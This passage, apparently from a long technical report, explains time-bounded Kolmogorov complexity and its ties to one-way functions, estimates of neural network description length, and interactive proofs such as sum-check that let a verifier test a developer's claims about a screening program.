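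Goldberg and colleagues also define versions that allow randomness. For rK^t, the program may toss coins and must output x with probability at least two thirds. Levin's measure has a similar version, rKt. For pK^t, the program may depend on a shared random string. The value is at most k if, for at least two thirds of the random strings, some program of at most k bits can use the string to output x within the time limit. Under standard assumptions, K^t exceeds rK^t by at most a logarithmic number of bits if the program without coin tosses gets a somewhat higher time limit.

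### The cost of exhaustive search

To compute K^t(x), a computer can run all programs in order of length, stop each one after t steps, and report the length of the first one that outputs x. There are about 2.2 × 10^12 programs of up to 40 bits, so with a limit of a million steps each, the search takes about 2 × 10^18 steps. A thousand processors each performing a billion steps a second would need 25 days.

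Each extra bit of program length doubles the work of the search. A machine that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have searched programs up to about 97 bits long. The twelve-yes rule takes 400 bits, and searching programs up to that length would require about 5 × 10^126 steps, even with a time limit slightly too low to print the screening program's full table.

A similar search computes Kt. To check whether Kt(x) is at most s, the computer gives each program of length ℓ a limit of 2^(s−ℓ) steps. There are 2^ℓ programs of that length, so each length takes about 2^s steps. For s = 115, the search over all lengths takes about 5 × 10^36 steps.

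The time limit also removes Chaitin's barrier. A theory with a small amount of arithmetic can prove any true statement of the form "K^t(x) is greater than s" by writing out every run, although the proof is as long as the search. The argument from Berry's paradox no longer works, because a program searching for a string with high K^t needs far more than t steps to find one.

That program also shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose it searches for a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print within ten million steps. If its code again takes 5,000 bits, the whole program has about 5,100 bits, and it eventually prints such a string. The string's K^t is therefore above a million, but its K is at most about 5,100. A completeness claim with a time limit is weaker than one without, since it rules out only shorter descriptions that finish within the limit. The weaker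 claim is often enough, because nobody can use a description that takes longer than the age of the universe to produce an answer.

### Certificates in one direction

A verifier can confirm that K^t(x) is at most s by running a program of at most s bits for t steps. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate for the claim that K^t(x) is greater than s. The problem of deciding between the two, given x, s and t, has the name MINKT. It is in NP because the program itself is a certificate for "yes". (The problem's size here is the length of x plus s plus t.)

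In route planning, too, it is easier to check a route's length than to prove that no route is shorter, but researchers have managed such proofs in particular cases. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone could check that its length was 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route was shorter than 855,528 units. In May 2004, after about 85 years of processor time, they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest.

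For programs in general, nobody knows a practical way to narrow the gap like this. If a search of all programs of up to 40 bits finds none that produces x within the time limit, then K^t(x) is above 40, but that still leaves a wide gap if the shortest known program has 420 bits. One difficulty is that changing a single bit of a program can completely change its output, so ruling out one program gives little information about similar ones.

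The same difficulty arises with logic circuits. Claude Shannon proved by counting in 1949 that almost every yes/no function of n inputs needs roughly 2^n/n gates, which is about 52,000 for 20 inputs. But for specific, naturally defined problems, researchers could long prove only lower bounds proportional to n. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that a paper of 24 November 2026 may contain the first such bound for general circuits that grows faster than n. As a step towards a result on multiplying matrices, an OpenAI model derived a lower bound of n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, on checking a list for duplicates. Specialists have not yet confirmed this part of the argument. Even if it is correct, the bound is far smaller than 2^n/n.

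Nobody knows whether MINKT is NP-complete. Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, notes that the same question about finding the smallest circuit for a given truth table has been open since Levin's original work on NP-completeness. He shows that satisfiability does reduce to the circuit problem if everyone has access to an idealised random function. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, give evidence in the other direction. Under cryptographic assumptions, they show that "gap" versions of both problems, which only require distinguishing low complexity from much higher complexity, are not NP-complete if the reduction must also translate the certificates.

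A fast method for any NP-complete problem would also solve MINKT, even if MINKT is not itself NP-complete. The best-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be satisfied when each of its conditions involves three variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. But *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for formulas with more than 10^10000 variables. The results also leave open whether P equals NP, as Eurasia Review explains, so they don't make short programs any easier to find in practice.

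### The connection with one-way functions

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible exactly when one-way functions exist.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if the time-limited description length K^t is *mildly hard on average* to compute. This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm fails to compute K^t(x) for at least a share 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings x, once n is large enough. The result holds for any polynomial time limit t(n) that is at least (1 + ε)n for some constant ε > 0.

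To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass define a function f that takes a number ℓ and a string slightly longer than n bits. It runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert f could compute K^t(z) by looking for an input that produces (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first ℓ that works is the length of the shortest program that prints z within t(n) steps.

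An inverter might succeed on typical outputs of f and still fail on typical random strings, so the proof has to compare the two. Every n-bit string z has a program of at most n + c bits, where c is a constant. The function f therefore produces z, paired with the length of its shortest program, with probability at least

2^(−(n+c)) / (n + c).

A uniform random draw produces z with probability 2^(−n). Failures can therefore be at most (n + c)·2^c times as common among random strings as among outputs of f. If the inverter fails rarely enough, it gives the right K^t for nearly all random strings, which contradicts the assumption that K^t is hard. This proof only rules out inverting f on almost all of its outputs, but a standard method due to Andrew Yao turns f into a fully one-way function.

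In the other direction, the proof starts from an earlier result that any one-way function yields a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The generator and seed together are a short description of the longer string, and almost no random string has a description that short. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string could therefore distinguish the generator's output from random strings, so no such algorithm exists if one-way functions exist.

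An algorithm that is right on most strings could still be wrong on all the generator's outputs, since they may be a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator whose outputs are only a small multiple of log n bits longer than its seed and keep nearly all of the seed's randomness. These outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that an algorithm that rarely errs must be right on many of them, which lets it distinguish them from random strings.

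The theorem concerns strings drawn uniformly at random, for which a crude guess is usually close. If a verifier always guesses that a million-bit string has a complexity of a million bits, she will be within about 20 bits for all but about one string in a million. If one-way functions exist, it is hard to do even slightly better. But a developer can choose a residue that is not a typical random string, and the guess can then be badly wrong.

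Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and they don't if P equals NP. The main candidates depend on factoring, the related discrete logarithm problem, or *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Large quantum computers could break the first two. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that is faster in theory on some lattice problems behind two encryption standards. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, it is still much slower than existing methods at the key sizes people use. Even if one candidate were completely broken, another function might still be one-way.

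### A patternless residue from a 256-bit secret

Suppose the screening program also sends each applicant to one of two review queues, and the developer's description covers only approvals and refusals. The queue assignments for all possible answer sheets form a residue of 1,048,576 bits, one for each sheet. The developer says that he chose each assignment by tossing a coin and stored the results, so no much shorter description exists. In fact, he used a pseudorandom generator to expand a 256-bit secret. If the generator's code takes 5,000 bits, the residue has a description of about 5,300 bits, roughly 200 times shorter than the residue itself.

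If the generator is secure, file compressors, statistical tests and neural networks trained to find patterns will all give practically the same results on its output as on coin tosses. A verifier who knew the generator's code could try every possible secret, but there are 2^256, or about 10^77.

A cleverer test would not help. If an efficient verifier certifies residues as having a K^t of at least 500,000 and never certifies one wrongly, she must reject every string the generator can produce. If she accepted even 1 percent of truly random strings, her verdicts would efficiently distinguish random strings from the generator's outputs, which no efficient test can do. She must therefore reject almost all residues, including those with no pattern. Tolerating some mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because she would have to accept generated residues almost as often as random ones.

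So if one-way functions exist, an efficient verifier working alone cannot usefully certify completeness. This result describes what happens as strings and secrets grow. Applying it to a particular generator with a 256-bit secret also requires assuming that nobody can break that generator in a reasonable time.

*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (Zimand, 2024) proves a related equivalence for ordinary K. One-way functions exist if and only if some efficient program can generate strings that every efficient compressor fails to compress nearly optimally in more than 1 percent of cases. A compressor fails when its output is more than about log² n bits longer than necessary. The proof uses a program that outputs either real random bits or a generator's output, depending on a coin toss. The verifier faces the same two possibilities with the queue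 assignments.

Conversely, if there were no one-way functions, then for any source of strings that a program can sample efficiently, an efficient algorithm could approximate K itself for most of the strings, at least for infinitely many lengths. K can still be uncomputable, because the algorithm may be wrong about some strings and slightly off for the rest. The approximation works because a string's complexity is usually close to log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the source produces it, and without one-way functions an efficient algorithm could estimate p.

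Anyone who knows the developer's secret can run the generator and refute his completeness claim in seconds. Cryptographers have shown that the builders of a system can use this kind of advantage to hide behaviour that efficient tests will not reveal.

### What researchers can prove without cryptography

Most results about the difficulty of finding short descriptions depend on unproved assumptions. The survey by Goldberg and colleagues gives this picture as of October 2026:

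| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can an efficient algorithm compute K^t for every string? | Not if one-way functions exist |
| Can an efficient algorithm compute Kt for every string? | Open |
| Can an efficient randomised algorithm compute rKt for every string? | No, with no assumptions |
| Would an efficient way to compute K^t exactly imply that P equals NP? | Open |
| Would an efficient way to estimate K^t make NP problems easy on typical inputs? | Open |

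The second question has long been open, although it looks easier than the first. The obvious search for Kt takes exponential time. Researchers know that some problems solvable in exponential time have no efficient solution, but they haven't proved that computing Kt is one of them.

In 2019, Oliveira proved that no efficient randomised algorithm can compute rKt. The proof combines two results about learning. If such an algorithm existed, it could distinguish the output tables of small circuits from random tables, and a known technique converts such a test into an efficient algorithm for learning small circuits. Another theorem states that if such a learning algorithm exists, then some problem that a randomised algorithm can solve in exponential time has no small circuits. But small circuits can translate every problem of that kind into questions about rKt, and rKt would itself have small circuits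 if it were easy to compute. Every such problem would then have small circuits, which contradicts the theorem. The result covers only algorithms that must work for every string, so it doesn't mean that a typical residue is hard to analyse.

An algorithm that decides whether a short program exists may also not help us find one. For satisfiability, yes/no answers are enough to find a solution. We ask whether the formula can still be true if the first variable is true, fix that variable accordingly, and move on to the next. For programs, we would need to ask whether some short program for x begins with a 1, but an algorithm for MINKT doesn't decide this. But Liu and Pass show that, for random strings, computing K^t is mildly hard on average exactly when finding a shortest program is.

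Without a time limit, knowing the length of a string's shortest program is almost enough to find a short program for it. Zimand uses a method from earlier work with Bauwens. Given a string and a number at least as large as its K, the method efficiently produces a program of nearly that length which outputs the string with high probability. But the method doesn't limit how long the program runs, so a verifier may be unable to check it.

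### What a time limit breaks

One convenient property that K has and K^t lacks is *symmetry of information*. Up to a logarithmic term, the complexity of two strings together is the complexity of one plus the complexity of the other given the first, in either order. Goldberg and colleagues note that this fails in general under time limits.

When programs have a time limit, a verifier who adds up the lengths of a system's parts one at a time may get a total that is too high because she took the parts in the wrong order. For example, suppose we have two random 1,000-bit primes and their product. If we describe the primes first, the pair takes about 2,000 bits, and the product needs almost no extra bits because a program can multiply the primes. If we describe the product first, it also takes about 2,000 bits. A program with unlimited time could then factor it, so the primes would need almost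 no extra bits. But if factoring is hard and the program has to finish quickly, we must add hundreds of bits to help it find the primes.

A time limit also weakens the link between probability and description length. If a short program can sample from a distribution, then a string with probability 1/1,024 has a K of at most about 10 bits plus a small overhead. But to decode those 10 bits, a program may have to rank every possible string by probability, which can take exponential time. A version of this bound holds for pK^t when the sampling program is efficient, but researchers don't know an equally good one for rK^t.

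The choice of universal machine matters more for K^t than for K. Switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to K, but for K^t it also changes the time limit, because an interpreter slows the program down.

### Descriptions in restricted languages

The shortest description can be easy to find and certify if we allow only descriptions of a particular kind. A *linear threshold function* gives each yes answer positive or negative points and approves the applicant if the total reaches a threshold. The twelve-yes rule is an example, with one point per yes answer and a threshold of 12. Goldberg and colleagues explain that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can efficiently find points and a threshold that fit any record for which such a rule exists.

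If no such rule fits, there is always a short proof. Suppose the one sheet that the screening program wrongly refuses has 18 yes answers. We can split those answers into three groups of six and make three new sheets, each with a different group changed to no. Each new sheet has 12 yes answers, so the program approves all three. If a rule with threshold θ matched the program, the three sheets would score at least 3θ in total. Each of the 18 answers is still yes on exactly two of them, so their total is also twice the original sheet's score. The program refuses the original sheet, so its score is below θ and the total is below 2θ. Then 3θ is less than 2θ, so θ is negative. A sheet with no yes answers scores zero, so the rule would approve it, but the program refuses it. These five sheets therefore prove that no rule of this kind matches the program.

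The method extends to rules that also give points for combinations of answers. With 20 questions, rules that use single answers and pairs have 211 numbers to choose, including a constant term. One such rule fits the screening program exactly. Let Y be the number of yes answers and D the number of answers that differ from the odd sheet, and approve if

(Y − 11.5) × D − 0.1 > 0.

For the odd sheet, D is zero and the result is −0.1. For every other sheet, D is at least 1, so the result is positive exactly when Y is at least 12. Multiplying out the brackets gives points only for single answers and pairs. The verifier now has a rule that uses pairs and a proof that no rule without them works, so she can certify that this description is the simplest by that standard. The standard doesn't measure length in bits, and the work grows quickly as the combinations get larger. With 200 questions, allowing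 triples means choosing more than 1.3 million numbers.

*Finite automata* are another example. An automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. An efficient algorithm can reduce any automaton to the smallest one that accepts the same inputs. For answer sheets of any length, the twelve-yes rule needs at least 13 states, one for each count from 0 to 11 and one for 12 or more, and 13 are enough. Each needs its own state because any two of them lead to different decisions after some further answers. For example, after 5 more yes answers, an applicant with 3 would have 8 and be refused, while one with 7 would have 12 and be approved.

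Even with such a proof, a much shorter description may exist in another language. An automaton that approves applicants with at least a million yes answers needs 1,000,001 states, but a program of a few hundred bits can count to a million.

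## Which estimates of description length can be computed for real models, and what do they show?

Threshold rules and small automata cannot describe a large language model, so researchers instead estimate how much information its weights, training data or outputs contain. Some of these estimates are upper bounds on description length, because they come with a code from which a computer could rebuild the original. Others may be too high or too low, and none of the estimates is a lower bound.

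### Compressing the weights

Exact compression shrinks a typical model file by about a third, and rounding the weights shrinks it further. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Requential Coding* that the best rounding methods store each weight in 4 bits or fewer, instead of 16 or 32, with a minor loss in performance. The size of the resulting file is an upper bound on the description length of the rounded model, which only approximates the original.

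Such a file can still be far longer than the shortest description of a large model trained on little data. Qiu and colleagues note that a model with billions of weights and only a few training examples must have a short description, since anyone could recreate it from the training code, the random seed and the examples. But one can round its weights only so far before its outputs change.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) measures how much a network's weights encode about the data by how much compression the network withstands. If a network solves its task with a small fraction of its weights, it should keep working after heavy compression. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights. With 1,000 of them, each needs about 10 bits for its position, plus bits for its value, with larger values needing more.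 A network with few non-zero weights, all small, therefore has a short program. A network with many large weights may also have a short program, because some smaller network might compute the same function.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates how much a model has stored about a text by counting the bits the model saves in encoding it. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) cites an estimate from that paper of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. The saving is the difference between two code lengths, either of which could be longer than necessary, so it could be above or below the true amount.

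### Structure and remainder

Finzi and colleagues start from the data instead of the weights. They look for the best two-part code that a program can use within a compute limit T. For randomly drawn data X, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length, P(X) is the probability it gives the data, and E is the average over X. The program must be able to calculate probabilities and generate samples within the limit. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures its structure. The second term, for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the remainder that the program cannot predict. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a remainder of a million bits, while a simple repeating pattern has little of either.

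The review-queue assignments that a developer generates from a 256-bit secret look like the coin tosses by this measure, although their time-bounded complexity is only about 5,300 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the secret is random and the generator is secure, an efficient observer finds almost no structure, and the remainder is nearly one bit per bit of output. The two measures differ because P* has to work for data drawn at random, so it cannot contain the particular secret. A large remainder therefore means that an efficient observer can learn little from the data, but the data may still have a short description.

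Searching all programs is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues consider only trained neural networks. They estimate a network's description length in two ways.

The simpler method uses the loss curve, which shows how many bits it takes to encode each token as training proceeds. Suppose a network trains on a million tokens and sees each one once. Before training on a token, the network assigns it a probability p, so encoding the token takes log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose the total is 2.3 million bits. Anyone with those bits and the training code can decode the tokens one at a time, training an identical network along the way, and finish with both the tokens and the trained network.

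If the final loss is 2 bits per token, the finished network can encode the million tokens in 2 million bits. The method counts those 2 million bits as remainder and the other 300,000 as structure. On a graph, the 300,000 bits are the area between the loss curve and its final level.

The 2.3 million bits are an upper bound for the tokens and the network together, but the 300,000 bits are not an upper bound for the network alone. Given the network, a better program might describe the tokens in 1.5 million bits, and the same subtraction would then leave up to 800,000 bits for the network. The subtraction also relies on symmetry of information, which fails under time limits. Finzi and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic and recommend it for rough comparisons.

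### A code that repeats the training

The more rigorous method uses a *teacher*, usually a network training on real data, and a *student*, which trains on samples it generates. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of samples using a random number generator with a known seed. An encoder with access to the teacher picks one, using a rule that makes the chosen sample a random draw from the teacher's distribution. The code records only the chosen sample's number. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the seed and these numbers can repeat the student's training exactly, without the teacher.

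The number of bits needed at step t is about KL(Q_t‖P_t), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the teacher's distribution Q_t from the student's distribution P_t. This is the average of log₂(Q_t/P_t) over samples from the teacher. If the student gives some reply a probability of 1/8 and the teacher always gives that reply, the divergence is 3 bits. If the two networks agree, it is zero, however unpredictable the text is. The whole code takes about

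Σ KL(Q_t‖P_t)

bits, plus a small overhead for each step.

Suppose each step uses a million tokens and the networks differ by 0.01 bits per token. Each step then takes 10,000 bits plus at most 32 bits of overhead, so 1,000 steps take about 10 million bits. Producing the code would be infeasible, because a standard encoder would have to draw around 2^10,000 samples at each step. Splitting each step into smaller blocks would make encoding faster but the code longer. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length without producing the code, by training the student on samples taken directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences.

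The estimated description length is about 1 bit per weight for language models whose size and training data make the best use of a given amount of computation. A model with a billion weights would then take about 125 megabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had much shorter descriptions, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how complicated a model is. The shorter descriptions also give a tighter guaranteed limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. For models with a billion or more weights, these limits are the tightest so far.

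This code length is an upper bound on the description length of the student, which resembles the teacher but is a different network. A developer who described a deployed model this way would still have to measure how often the student's outputs differ from the model's. The description would also be unreadable, because it would consist of instructions for repeating a training run.

### What the epiplexity experiments found

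Finzi and colleagues tested their estimates on *cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Language models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The models quickly learned rule 15, which gave low estimates of both structure and remainder. They made no progress on rule 30, so the estimate counted nearly everything as remainder. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, which gave a high estimate of structure and a moderate remainder.

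They also compared web text, chess games and small images, using networks with up to 160 million weights. Text had the most structure and images the least. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was remainder, such as exact pixel values. Even for text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

The order of the data also affects the estimates. Structure and remainder were both higher when each chess game listed the final board before the moves than when the moves came first, because the network had to infer how the game could have reached that board. Networks trained on this harder order were later better at evaluating which side was ahead in a position, and about equally good at chess puzzles. The loss-curve method usually gives an estimate several times larger than the teacher–student method does, though the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

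Both methods require a training run, so some researchers use a quicker formula in place of epiplexity. The formula scores a linear predictor, fitted to a network's internal representation, by how evenly it uses different directions. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves that two representations can have identical scores even when one allows perfect classification and the other allows nothing better than guessing. The formula does not produce a code, so its score does not bound description length. Epiplexity has a similar limitation. It measures how much structure a network learns but not what that structure is about, which someone checking whether a screening program obeys a rule would also need to know.

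### Description length relative to a language model

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, makes description length easy to compute by replacing the universal machine with a particular language model. The model uses random numbers to choose each token, so those numbers determine its whole output. A program for a text x is a string of bits that fixes the random numbers precisely enough to make the model write x. If model M writes x with probability P_M(x | y) after prompt y, the shortest program is less than 2 bits longer than

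−log₂ P_M(x | y),

and never shorter. Multiplying the model's next-token probabilities along the text gives P_M, so no search is necessary.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Pass charges for this thinking time logarithmically, as Levin's Kt does. Let H be a sampled line of reasoning, H_t its first t tokens, and κ(t) the cost of an attempt that uses those t tokens. For an answer z, the complexity along H is

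min over t of { −log₂ P_M(z | y, H_t) + log₂ κ(t) }.

The final measure, pKt, is the median of this quantity over the lines of reasoning the model might produce.

Suppose a model that answers at once gives z a probability of 2^(−20) and uses 64 units of computation. The total is 20 + 6 = 26 bits. After some reasoning, the probability rises to 1/2 and the computation to 16,384 units, for a total of 1 + 14 = 15 bits. If no other stopping point gives a lower total, the complexity is 15 bits. Repeating the attempt from that point until it succeeds would take an average of 2^15, or 32,768, units of computation.

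The value of a prompt is the number of bits by which it lowers pKt. To estimate it, Pass samples k lines of reasoning with the prompt and k without, and takes the median of each group. With probability at least

1 − 4e^(−2kζ²),

both sample medians lie between the true quantiles at ½ − ζ and ½ + ζ. For 64 samples and ζ = 0.2, this gives 97.6 percent confidence that each sample median is between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Narrowing the range to the 45th and 55th percentiles takes about 880 samples for 95 percent confidence. If the values vary widely, even a narrow range of percentiles can cover many bits.

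Pass tried the measure on 12 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using a model with 1.5 billion weights and 64 samples in each condition. The prompt was the first step of a correct solution, placed at the start of the model's reasoning. In six problems, the step had a positive value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. In five of those six, it made the correct answer less likely when the model had to answer immediately, and helped only by shortening or improving the reasoning that followed. In the other six problems, its effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, although the step was correct. Pass presents the experiment as an illustration, and it is too small to show how often hints help.

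A verifier could use the measure to test a description, with the description as the prompt and a system's recorded decisions as the text. About a quarter of the screening program's decisions are approvals, so a model given only this proportion needs about 810 bits to encode 1,000 decisions. A model that also has the answer sheets and applies the twelve-yes rule without error needs almost none. A model that miscounts the answers would need more bits even though the rule is just as accurate, so the measure depends on how well a particular model can use the description.

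Pass acknowledges that padding can distort the results. If somebody adds a long random string to a proof and includes the same string in the prompt, the prompt gets credit for hundreds or thousands of bits without contributing to the mathematics. One remedy is to measure only whether a checker accepts the proof. Where no checker exists, Pass suggests having a model reword the text, which might remove the padding, but leaves this for future work.

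Pass's measure is nearly exact for the chosen model, but it is weak evidence about Kolmogorov complexity (K). To get an upper bound on K, we have to add the length of the model, and in the experiment the small model's weights alone take 24 billion bits. The measure is not a lower bound either, since a model may give a very low probability to a string that a short program can print. Switching models can also change the measure by far more than the few thousand bits by which K usually differs between two universal machines.

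Adrian Cosma's related *prompting complexity* is the length of the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text when the model always picks its most likely next token. The prompt serves as the description, which is closer to what a person means by a short description. However, Pass notes that the only known way to compute prompting complexity is to try every prompt, which takes exponential time.

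### Training a network to have a short description

Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions, however long the network's description is. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) studies training objectives that add the two parts of a two-part code: the length of the network's description and the length of the data when encoded using the network's predictions. Measuring the first part requires a code for the weights, and a poor choice of code can give a simple function a long description.

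They prove that some codes for transformers are nearly as good as any code could be. As the number of layers and the length of the context grow, the shortest total length comes within a constant of

min over f of { K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f) },

where f ranges over all computable models and p(Y | X; f) is the probability that f gives the correct outputs Y for the inputs X. No two-part code can beat this by more than a constant. The proof builds a transformer that interprets programs, with the program stored in extra tokens in front of the input. A program of 500 bits then adds 500 bits to the network's description. Shaw and colleagues also construct a version that standard training methods can try to minimise, in which groups of weights cluster around a few shared values.

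The theorem is about the shortest code that exists, which training may not find. The researchers tested this on *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained networks from random weights and also built a solution by hand, using a program that compiles rules into transformer weights.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Length of the network's description | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
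|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Predictions only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Predictions and description length | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Predictions and description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built network correctly scores better on the objective, but training from random weights produced a network whose description was about 3,200 times longer. That network fit the training data perfectly but did little better than guessing on longer strings. The same difficulty appeared in a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. Shaw and colleagues suspect that the weights settled around one shared value too early, when several values would have given a shorter code.

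### Asking language models for short programs

A language model can also search directly for a short program that reproduces the data, and the length of any such program it finds is a certified upper bound on K.

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 74-byte sequence made up of several counting patterns and some arbitrary numbers. The sequence takes 592 bits to store directly, and the file compressor gzip makes it longer. Encoding it with a language model's probabilities takes 416 bits, not counting the model's weights. A six-line program in a small language designed for such sequences takes 320 bits.

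Yoran and colleagues asked models to write the shortest Python program that would produce a short piece of text, audio or DNA. GPT-4o's programs failed to reproduce the data about 40 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-405B's failed 78 percent of the time. Much smaller models that the researchers trained on artificial patterns did better than both on such patterns, but struggled with real data. These results are for models from 2024, and current models are much better at programming.

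*CodeGolf Bench* (2026) tests how short a program models can write to solve each of 115 programming problems in 60 languages, and ranks their programs against those of human competitors. A high rank shows that a program is short by human standards, but people may have missed shorter ones.

A short program that reproduces a sample of a system's behaviour may still be wrong about the rest. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) tested six models with up to 32 billion weights on identifying hidden programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. Depending on the model, 34 to 63 percent of runs returned a wrong program and 17 to 33 percent a correct one. The runs that returned a program did so after an average of between two and three examples, few enough that many programs would have fitted them. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) notes the same problem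 in ARC puzzles, where a program can reproduce every worked example and still fail on the test.

### Short descriptions that a search misses

Rule 30 has a very short exact description, although the language models learned nothing about it. A program of a few hundred bits can apply the rule 48 times to 64 cells. That takes only 3,072 cell updates, much less work than running a language model once, so the compute limit doesn't explain the failure. The estimate reflects what the networks learned from training, and a different kind of program would have given a far shorter code.

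Finzi and colleagues found with rule 54 that a change of method could reveal a shorter description. Networks that predicted the final row directly learned more and more complicated patterns as the compute budget grew. Networks that worked through the intermediate rows did worse at small budgets, but above a certain budget they suddenly did better. The estimates of both structure and total description length then dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule. Estimates made only below that budget would have made the data seem much more complicated than they are.

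OpenAI's Parameter Golf challenge of 2026 shows how much pattern a first attempt can miss in ordinary text. Participants had to train a language model in ten minutes on eight processors and fit its code and compressed weights into 16 million bytes. The size limit capped the length of the description, and the score, which was the number of bits the model needed per byte of unseen text, rewarded a smaller residue. More than 1,000 people took part, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed 2,037 submissions in *Parameter Golf*. CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* lists scores of 1.2244 for OpenAI's starting model and 1.0565 for the best entry. On a billion bytes of similar text, the best entry would save about 168 million bits, so the starting model's residue contained a great deal of pattern.

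How much a failed search matters depends on how likely it was to find a short description if one existed. Parameter Golf has had more than 2,000 submissions, so a further large gain is probably hard to find under the same limits, but this is not evidence that none exists. For the queue assignments, the verifier learns nothing from a failed search, because efficient compressors cannot distinguish a secure generator's output from coin tosses.

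## Can a developer prove to a weaker checker that a description matches?

A developer knows more than an outside verifier about how the system was built, and he may have a thousand times her computing power. If he can produce evidence that is hard to find but easy to check, she can use his work without trusting him.

One input on which the description and the system differ is enough to prove a mismatch. Checking that two logic circuits match on every input is a coNP-complete problem, and nobody knows a kind of short written proof that works for every matching pair. But the developer and the verifier can also exchange messages, and the verifier will almost certainly catch a false claim if she asks questions that the developer cannot predict. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) cites the theorem IP = PSPACE as evidence of how much interaction helps. The theorem implies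 that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince an efficient verifier of the right answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including whether two circuits always agree.

### The sum-check protocol

The theorem builds on a protocol by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan for verifying a sum with a huge number of terms. Suppose the developer claims that the twelve-yes rule and the screening program disagree on exactly one of the 1,048,576 answer sheets. The verifier could confirm this herself in a second, but the protocol works the same way when there are more questions.

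First, they turn disagreement into a polynomial. They write yes as 1 and no as 0, and replace the logic gates in both programs with arithmetic: NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes a + b − ab. If s is the program's output and d the rule's, then

s + d − 2sd

is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. Written out in terms of the 20 answers, this is a polynomial g(x₁, …, x₂₀), and the developer's claim is that its values on all the sheets add up to 1. We assume that no answer appears in g to a power above 10.

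All arithmetic is modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, so there are about 2^61 possible numbers, which form a *finite field*. The number of mismatches is at most 1,048,576, far too small to wrap around.

In the first round, the developer leaves the first answer open as a variable t and adds up g over all combinations of the other 19. He sends the result, a polynomial g₁(t) with at most 11 coefficients. g₁(0) should be the number of mismatches among sheets where the first answer is no, and g₁(1) the number among those where it is yes. The verifier checks that these two values add up to 1. She then picks a random number r₁ from the field, and he has to show that g₁(r₁) is the correct value of a sum with half as many terms. Each later round fixes one more answer in the same way.

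| Round | Developer sends | Verifier checks | Terms left in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁(t) | g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 | 524,288 |
| 2 | g₂(t) | g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁) | 262,144 |
| 3 to 19 | g₃(t) to g₁₉(t) | The same, with the previous round's value | Half as many each time |
| 20 | g₂₀(t) | g₂₀(0) + g₂₀(1) = g₁₉(r₁₉) | 1 |
| Final check | Nothing | g₂₀(r₂₀) = g(r₁, …, r₂₀) | None |

For the final check, she evaluates g once herself, using the random numbers in place of the zeros and ones.

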